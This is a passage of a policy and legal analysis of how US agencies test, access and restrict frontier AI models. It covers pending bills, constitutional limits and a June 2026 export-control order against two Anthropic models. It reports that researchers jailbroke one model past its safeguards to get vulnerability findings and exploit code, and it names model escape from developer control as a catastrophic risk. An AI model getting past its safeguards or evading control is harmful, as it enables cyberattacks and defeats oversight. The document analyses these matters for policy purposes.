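Officials could still delay a release for a long time. A developer would have to "participate in the program" before release, but the bill does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test. If the department decided that participation lasts until its tests are complete, it could keep a model off the market by not completing them. The bill would not stop officials from doing this deliberately, and a staff shortage could have the same effect. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill provides no new funding. The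 blog called it a "de facto regulatory scheme", which seems fair, since the department could delay releases without any formal power to refuse them.

The bill is stricter with the department in other respects. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

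### Private assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put private organisations between the developer and the government. A very large developer would have to give its licensed independent verification organisation timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect its secrets. The verification organisation would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

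The assessor would report at least every six months and send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive a summary, including the assessor's opinion of the plan, within 30 days of the original report.

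The bill does not give the Under Secretary a general right to test a model directly. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", a term the bill leaves undefined. The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for any of three purposes:

- to reproduce or validate earlier findings;
- to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections;
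- to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a safety incident.

An official could use the first of these purposes to order a repeat of almost any assessment. The bill does not limit how often this may happen or require the official to give reasons.

The bill keeps officials out of the testing itself, but the Under Secretary would have even more influence over it through licensing. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the applicant's plan, including the assessor's tests and methods, is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation. An Under Secretary who wanted tougher testing could therefore reject mild plans until applicants submitted stricter ones, and one who wanted lighter testing could do the reverse.

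Assessors may also be too lenient, because the developer chooses its own assessor and presumably pays it. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result in the separate yearly audit of large developers. It has no such ban for verification organisations and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. However, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an assessor whose verified models failed to meet the standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. To protect its licence, an assessor might report every conceivable weakness, which would make its reports less useful.

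### Necessity and purpose

All these laws and bills use some version of a necessity test, but the wording varies:

| Law or bill | What the test covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Additional information from a provider | Necessary to assess compliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Data that authorities request | Strictly necessary |
| EU regulation of July 2026 | Type of access to a model | Appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
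| Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data, weights and design details | Necessary to carry out the programme |
| FRONTIER Act | An assessor's access | Reasonably necessary |
| FRONTIER Act | Ad hoc assessments | As the Under Secretary determines necessary |

An adjective such as "necessary" probably matters less than the purpose that follows it. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the programme would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Almost any document a developer holds could be necessary for such a wide purpose. If the purpose were to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, officials would struggle to justify demanding the company's sales forecasts.

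A necessity test also works better if the statute sets an order of steps. Article 92 does this for compliance checks by requiring the AI Office to show that documents were not enough. A legislature could also require an agency to explain in writing, before it demands weights, why queries to the running model would not answer its question. Officials could still demand the weights when they need them, and a court would have a specific claim to check.

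A fixed purpose should also limit what officials do with a model once they have it. This matters most for the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and could use a model that finds software vulnerabilities in that work. Insurance Journal reported that the NSA kept working with Anthropic after the Defense Secretary moved to remove the company from military workflows. An agency that both tests and uses models may want access for reasons unrelated to safety. A ban on using test copies for anything except evaluation would address this directly.

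### Sharing and security

A ban on passing data to other agencies encourages developers to be frank. The AI Security and Innovation Act comes close to such a ban by prohibiting the use of developers' own information for regulation. This has a serious drawback, because if CAISI discovered that a model could help someone make a pathogen, its evidence could not support a regulatory response. A better rule would forbid sharing except for evidence of a defined danger, and would require officials to record in writing what they shared and with whom.

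The FRONTIER Act is much looser. Assessment reports would go to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in. One provision gives the states redacted copies, but another lets them opt in to receive the reports and does not mention redactions. The bill exempts material held by the Under Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption does not cover requests under state public-records laws, so a trade secret that the Under Secretary could withhold might still become public through a state request.

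The agency also needs a legal duty to keep what it collects secure, because a government copy of the weights is one more target for thieves. Article 78 imposes such a duty on European authorities. The FRONTIER Act would allow only staff who need incident and risk reports to see them, and would require rules for handling sensitive information securely. The Risk Evaluation Act has no confidentiality or security clause, even though it would let the government collect the weights of every leading American model. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but punishing an official does not recover stolen weights. The safest rule is for officials to test the model on the developer's machines unless they can show this would spoil the test.

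### Published test methods

An agency that publishes its test methods has less freedom to treat similar models differently. A developer can run the tests itself before release, and outsiders can see whether officials applied them consistently. The NSA's benchmarks do not offer this protection because they are classified, although the order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

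If the agency published its tests in full, developers could train models on the questions, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The agency can reduce both problems by publishing the procedure, the abilities it measures and the scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. This limits officials less than full publication would, since they could still choose unusually hard questions for one company. An independent expert with a security clearance could check for that.

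Legislators also need to require publication, not just impose duties that depend on it. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, for instance, the Secretary of Commerce has to apply published methods in a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published any, so an official who wanted more freedom could publish none.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

A testing deadline has little effect unless the statute specifies what happens if officials miss it. The American AI Security Act, the November 2026 bill described earlier, would let the developer release its model after a missed deadline. A stricter law could bar release until officials finish testing.

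A rough calculation helps to compare these two defaults. Suppose officials need *d* more days, and each day of delay costs the public *B* in lost benefits. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a danger that the remaining tests would reveal and that would otherwise cause a loss of *L*. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *d* × *B*.

If the tests need 20 more days and each day is worth $5 million, waiting costs $100 million. With a possible loss of $10 billion, waiting pays only if *p* is above 1 per cent. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a quick withdrawal might limit the loss to $1 billion, and *p* would then have to be above 10 per cent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawal can't limit the loss, because people will have copied them. This is a good reason to allow release by default for hosted models and to continue the bar by default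 for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

The default also affects how people behave before the deadline. If release is automatic once the deadline passes, a developer can gain by handing over material late. If the model stays barred until the agency decides, officials lose little by working slowly, and a cut to the agency's budget can keep new models from being released. American merger law partly addresses the problem of late material. When antitrust officials make a second request for documents, the waiting period normally runs until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied.

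An AI statute could copy this by starting the clock only when the developer has provided the access that officials properly requested. It would then have to stop officials from repeatedly claiming that something is missing. It could, for example, give them five working days to list every gap, after which the clock would start regardless.

Existing laws and bills mostly avoid the problem. The EU regulation sets deadlines for providers but not for the Commission's evaluations, and a provider can sell its model while an evaluation is under way. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 does not bind developers, because participation is voluntary.

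### Constitutional limits on inspection

A compulsory system in the United States must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Two Supreme Court cases show what the amendment would require of an AI statute.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners have less reason to expect privacy. It held that the Constitution allows warrantless inspections in such industries only under three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners what inspectors may examine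 and limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes it harder for an AI agency to rely on *Burger*. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court also noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

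Frontier AI may not qualify as a fifth closely regulated industry. Supporters of including it could point to its danger, the common feature of the four industries in *Patel*. But federal regulation of AI is new and limited, and the Court refused to include hotels even though cities and states had regulated them for centuries. A careful legislature would assume that the exception does not apply.

The Risk Evaluation Act is vulnerable on this point because it would require developers to hand over weights on request and does not provide for review of the request beforehand. A developer that spent 30 days contesting a demand and lost could owe at least $30 million in fines. The government could reply that a written request from a civilian agency is less intrusive than a police officer at the counter, and that a developer could go to court before paying. Congress could remove most of the doubt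 by letting a developer challenge a demand before a judge within a few days and suspending the fines until the judge rules.

Using private assessors might not avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations. A developer could similarly argue that an assessor it must admit under the FRONTIER Act is acting for the government.

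### Constitutional limits on disclosing trade secrets

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) deals with what the government may do with secrets after it receives them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them.

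The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking that required compensation. From 1978 the statute allowed some disclosure, and Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted knowing those terms. A legislature should therefore set its disclosure rules before the agency collects anything. If Congress promised secrecy for model weights and later allowed their disclosure, the government could face very large claims.

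Congress might not be able to avoid those claims just by announcing in advance that it will disclose everything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court treated Monsanto's permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable government benefit, but not the sale of raisins. An AI developer would argue that selling software is ordinary business, like selling raisins, and the government would answer that a model able to assist with weapons is closer to a pesticide. The government's argument is stronger for test results about a specific danger than for source code or weights, whose value is mostly commercial.

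### Whether voluntary access wins more cooperation

The main argument against compulsion is that it might produce less information than voluntary cooperation. A developer's engineers know where a model is weak and which tests would expose it, and no statute can list everything a helpful engineer might mention. Once refusals carry fines, lawyers are likely to review every answer and supply only what the request requires. CAISI's experience gives this argument some support, since developers often weakened or removed safeguards for its tests when they had no duty to.

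That record is weak evidence about compulsory access. Only developers that wanted to cooperate signed agreements, and a company with a dangerous model to hide could decline. Cooperating also carried little risk while CAISI's findings had no legal consequences. Companies may behave differently when a bad result could delay a product worth billions, which is when the public most needs the information.

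A government can combine voluntary and statutory access. The EU's structured dialogue lets officials and developers talk informally first, and officials can make a legal demand if the talks fail. If a statute guaranteed a minimum level of access, friendly developers could still offer more. Lawyers might still make engineers more cautious, but that seems a smaller loss than having no access to the companies that refuse.

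A developer also has a reason to share less with CAISI, even under a voluntary agreement, if it expects its test results to reach the Commerce Department officials who can restrict its models.

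## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's power to restrict models comes from export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods, software and technical know-how sent abroad. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this power to require a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and most customers had no access until the department lifted the controls 18 days later.

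### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Fable went on general sale. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests for help with hacking.

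Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Until further notice, Anthropic would need an individual licence to give either model to a foreign person anywhere, and it risked criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Foreign persons included some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

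On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos at more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos, but the controls on Fable remained. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

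### What set off the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, so the government's case is known mainly through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

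*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's. According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and export controls were the last resort. Anthropic's first response, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

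Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing comparable. The tests don't show whether officials asked for a fix before sending the letter.

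Another explanation is that officials feared China would gain access. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns foreign military intelligence, which fits the concern about China better than it fits the jailbreak. Lutnick also wrote in his letter of 26 June that the department had assessed "diversion risks", which is consistent with this explanation.

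The government had a serious reason to act quickly. Amazon was a credible witness with money at stake in Anthropic's success, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. If Fable's safeguards failed broadly, anyone with an account could have used those abilities. Officials cannot take back an exploit once an attacker has built it, whereas they can lift an order after two weeks.

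Anthropic also had a serious objection. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would stop almost every release. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Hoefer traces the disagreement to two tests of risk. The first measures how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which makes Anthropic's comparison with weaker models close to decisive. The second depends only on whether the model has a dangerous ability, so the comparison is irrelevant. This second test is easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The department never stated which test it used.

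The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised officials earlier access to future models. The order may therefore have improved safety. But the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and if the technique gave attackers nothing new, it inconveniences users for very little gain in safety.

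### The two legal grounds

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in the executive order of 2 June did not protect Anthropic, because it left the department's existing powers alone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, but never one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identified two grounds in the letter and found the use of both novel.

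The first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but only after the technologies have been through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

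The section limits all its controls, including interim ones, to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up the interagency process. The government could argue that an interim control is useless if officials must first wait for public comments, but such a control would still be useful between that identification and a final regulation. This ground looks weak unless an earlier process had already identified the models.

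The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a military-intelligence service of certain countries will benefit. These countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with others, such as Iran and North Korea, that the section includes by reference. The risk may be that the item reaches such a service or that someone uses it to develop, operate or maintain military items in support of one. A risk that Russian military intelligence would use Fable to build hacking tools could therefore justify a licence requirement, whether or not the tools counted as military items.

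The regulation does not define its "unacceptable risk" standard, which leaves the Secretary wide discretion. The geographical limit is much firmer, which makes the worldwide order hard to explain, since it covers a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. The department might answer that foreign agents can hide behind accounts in friendly countries, but that reasoning would turn almost any country-specific control into a global one.

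Both grounds also depend on whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This definition fits a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights, but it fits a customer less well because the customer receives only answers while the weights stay on the company's servers.

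BIS itself had taken a narrower view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The department's best reply may be that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some of a model's answers, such as information needed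 to build a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. But that theory would more easily justify controls on dangerous answers than a ban on all use.

### Notice, reasons and court review

These legal doubts mattered less in practice than they would have for most federal agencies. Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The department does not have to publish draft rules for comment, or give the brief reasons that agencies normally must give when they refuse a written request. People also cannot use the Act to ask a court to set aside a decision as arbitrary.

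The loss of court review matters most. Even under the ordinary law, an agency often owes a single company little formal procedure before sending it an order. The main constraint on officials is usually the prospect of having to defend their reasons and evidence to a judge afterwards. Lutnick could omit his reasons from the letter because he was unlikely to have to defend them in court.

Companies still have some protection. The department must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but a company could get that hearing only by disobeying first and risking prosecution. Courts can also hear constitutional claims and claims that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered a claim of the second kind from a Chinese textile company and looked for a breach of a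 clear and mandatory limit, but the company lost. The federal appeals court for the western states had gone further in 2021, calling the department's functions under the 2018 Act "in effect, judicially unreviewable", according to Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) lists twelve questions that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked what evidence supported the finding of risk, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. A statute could have required the department to answer those questions in the order itself. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk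 before an emergency order.

### The Legion suit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It had a strong reason not to sue, because it was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and it relied on Fable and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "existential".

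Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has largely protected from economic sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack that protection. But section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use section 4817 to control technology covered by the same protection. If a court accepted that a model is informational material, Legion might therefore have relied on a clear statutory limit, at least against the first ground.

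No court ruled on any of this. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Once Fable was available again, a judge had no order left to suspend. An agency that restricts a model for a few weeks may therefore avoid judicial review even where the law provides for it, unless the statute gives courts a very short deadline or lets customers claim damages afterwards.

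### OpenAI's staged release

Officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month without issuing an order. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

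Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the company also objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Nobody has reported a threat, but both Anthropic models were already off when officials made the request, so OpenAI could see what might follow a refusal.

The comparison helps in judging whether officials singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and in August a federal judge ruled that it had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The export order came from another department, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials also had a real concern about models with strong hacking abilities.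 Two cases are too few to show why officials treated Anthropic more harshly, but the reason may be that Fable was already on sale with a known jailbreak, that they thought the company uncooperative, or that it was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

One order also cannot show how often officials with this much freedom make mistakes. That would take a series of decisions, including cases where they left a dangerous model alone. Whether or not Lutnick was right about the danger, the order establishes that one Secretary could take two leading models off the market worldwide without publishing evidence, setting an end date or defending the decision in court.

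Limits on formal orders would also not cover requests like the OpenAI one. A request needs no trigger or finding, and it leaves a customer like Legion with no order to challenge. If Congress made orders harder to issue, officials might make more requests instead. A duty to record each request and publish it after a fixed period would at least let outsiders see how often officials make such requests.

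## Powers to delay, suspend or withdraw a model

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials stop a dangerous AI model. Officials who want to stop one must use a power meant for another field, as Lutnick did in June, or persuade the developer to hold it back. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September did not change this. It consists largely of voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

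Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only certain users, purposes or channels. It could also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. Violators could face a penalty of $10 million for each day they disobey an order, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

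The Secretary could act only against a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. However, an order would normally also cover modified versions of that model and later models that the developer trained largely on its outputs, whatever their size.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, as noted earlier, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a frontier model doing one of the following:

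- giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The $1 billion threshold applies to each incident, so it would exclude a thousand separate cyberattacks that a model helped criminals carry out, even if they cost $10 million each and $10 billion in total. Mass political manipulation is not on the list. The bill does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it is unclear whether it would count a company's lost sales. The bill also excludes the federal government's own lawful activity, so the dangers of a lawful military use could not justify an order.

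According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading developers caused harm on this scale. The Secretary could still issue an order, because the finding only has to establish a risk of harm. An escape that did little damage could be good evidence of what the same model might do next time.

The word "imminent" narrows the power much less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk can qualify even if the harm is years away. For example, a model on sale today that might help someone release a pathogen in three years presents a risk today. On this reading, nearly every catastrophic risk from a model already in use is imminent.

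A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by calling these "emergency" orders, and that a 45-day order makes sense only against a danger expected soon. Some arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, spread evenly over the year. Suspending it for 45 days reduces that chance by about 1 in 8,000. If attackers were about to use the model and the whole risk fell within the next month, the same order would avoid all of it. The definition does not distinguish between these cases, but Congress could do so by requiring a finding that the harm might occur before a slower procedure could prevent it.

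The definition also sets no minimum probability. "Material" presumably excludes remote chances, but one Secretary could treat 1 in 1,000 as material while another could require at least 1 in 20. Section 8 would not require the Secretary to consider the harm an order would do to hospitals and businesses that relied on the model. The bill's ordinary safety standard does weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, so a model could meet that standard and still carry enough risk for an emergency order.

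### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill then sets a timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees |
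| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if it has not already ended |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing the order. An official who thinks there is no time for these steps may skip them by explaining why in writing, but must promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. Every order must describe the source of the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how.

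The procedure requires little expert advice. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, and a final order needs one only if the Secretary has published relevant methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement. Section 8 does not mention CAISI.

The hearing is the developer's first chance to test the evidence. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 doesn't exempt classified material from this requirement, so officials who relied on intelligence reports might have to disclose them to the company. However, the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether the evidence is adequate.

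A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing early. The Secretary has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses seven days after the decision, so a developer that asks on the first day can limit the order to about 37 days. One that waits until day 8 may gain nothing. A Secretary who misses the 30-day deadline can keep the order in force until day 45, but no final order can follow until the Secretary decides, so the restriction would end on day 45 if there were still no decision.

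A final order requires a full written finding that gives its factual basis and the main reasons. The Secretary may renew the order every 90 days, any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A restriction could therefore last for years, but it would lapse if the Secretary did not renew it.

The Secretary must also lift an order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets the stated criteria or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for this at any stage and must receive an answer within 14 days. This partly makes up for the lack of a rule requiring orders to be proportionate, because a developer that thinks a total ban goes too far can immediately ask the Secretary to remove the parts that the danger does not require.

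The public would learn less than Congress. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but does not have to publish provisional ones, so a model could become unavailable for six weeks without any official explanation.

### When a court could intervene

The federal district court in Washington, DC, would hear all challenges to emergency orders and would have to expedite them. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, which the Secretary would never have to do. If the provisional order lapsed on day 45, the bill would provide no way to get a ruling on whether the evidence had justified it. The main protection against abuse is that the Secretary could not then repeat the order without materially different facts.

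The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to section 8 itself or to the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. A developer that thought an order was punishment for its political criticism would be challenging the Secretary's motive for that one order, which does not obviously fit the exception. This is a realistic worry, since a judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism.

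Even a final order would be hard to pause. Courts can often pause an order during a case if the challenger seems likely to win. The FRONTIER Act would allow a pause only if the court determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require the court to decide whether the order is lawful before pausing it. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days of the filing but would have no deadline for judgment, so a 90-day order could expire before the court ruled.

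Congress could defend the early bar on review because a judge in the first week would have little evidence about a possible weapon, and mistakenly restoring access might lead to deaths. This argument supports a week or two without review, but not a power for the Secretary to take a model off the market for 45 days without ever defending the decision in court.

### Section 8 and the June order

Section 8 would have covered the June dispute only if Anthropic had trained the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has not published the figure. If training used fewer, Lutnick could not have issued an emergency order, and section 8 would not have restricted his export-control powers either.

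Assuming the model was covered, Lutnick would have had to determine that the jailbreak created a material risk of an attack on the required scale. If the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, as Sacks claimed, it could meet that test. The few minor, already known flaws that Anthropic described would not.

Anthropic's best evidence was that weaker models could produce the same code, and the bill is inconsistent about whether that counts. It excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model, so availability through a rival model is not enough. But the definition also requires that the help with a weapon be "not publicly available", and anyone could buy access to some of those weaker models. The government would rely on the first clause and Anthropic on the second. Congress should choose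 between them, because the choice could decide most disputes over jailbreaks.

The procedure would have improved on what happened. The government would have had to state the order's basis and the criteria for lifting it, which would have answered one of the questions four House members sent Lutnick on 18 June. The congressional committees would have had the government's explanation by 15 June. If Anthropic had applied on 13 June to have the order lifted, it would have received a written answer by 27 June.

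Court review would probably not have come before the department lifted its controls on 30 June. A provisional order served on 12 June could have run until 27 July. If Anthropic had not asked for a hearing, Lutnick could have issued a final order once the ten-day period ended on 22 June. But he would have had little reason to, because the provisional order would still have had five weeks left and a court could have reviewed the final one.

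### The exclusivity clause

Federal officials, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have a court declare it so. Congress has a good reason to include such a clause, because without it an official could avoid the hearing and the deadlines by sending an export-control letter.

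However, the clause covers only actions taken wholly or in substantial part because of imminent catastrophic risk. One of the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter was the risk that foreign military intelligence would benefit from the models. An official could rely on that ground alone and keep all the freedom that export law allows. Officials would therefore face stricter limits when they feared a mass-casualty attack than when they feared something less serious.

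Anthropic could reply that officials worry about foreign spies mainly because the spies might use the model for a devastating cyberattack. In that case the order would rest in substantial part on a catastrophic risk, and section 8 would apply. But Lutnick gave no reasons, so the company would have to prove the real reason from the government's internal records. The clause would give officials a reason not to explain their orders, because an explanation would make them easier to sue.

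The clause may also cover informal pressure, since it applies to any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. That could include the White House's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, if officials made the request because they feared a catastrophe. A court could declare such a request unlawful, but a company that has decided to cooperate is unlikely to ask a court to do so.

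A better clause would depend on what the action does. Congress could require the section 8 procedure whenever officials take a model away from the American public because of its abilities, whatever reason they give. The clause would not cover ordinary export controls on sending a model's weights to particular countries.

### Other designs for a stopping power

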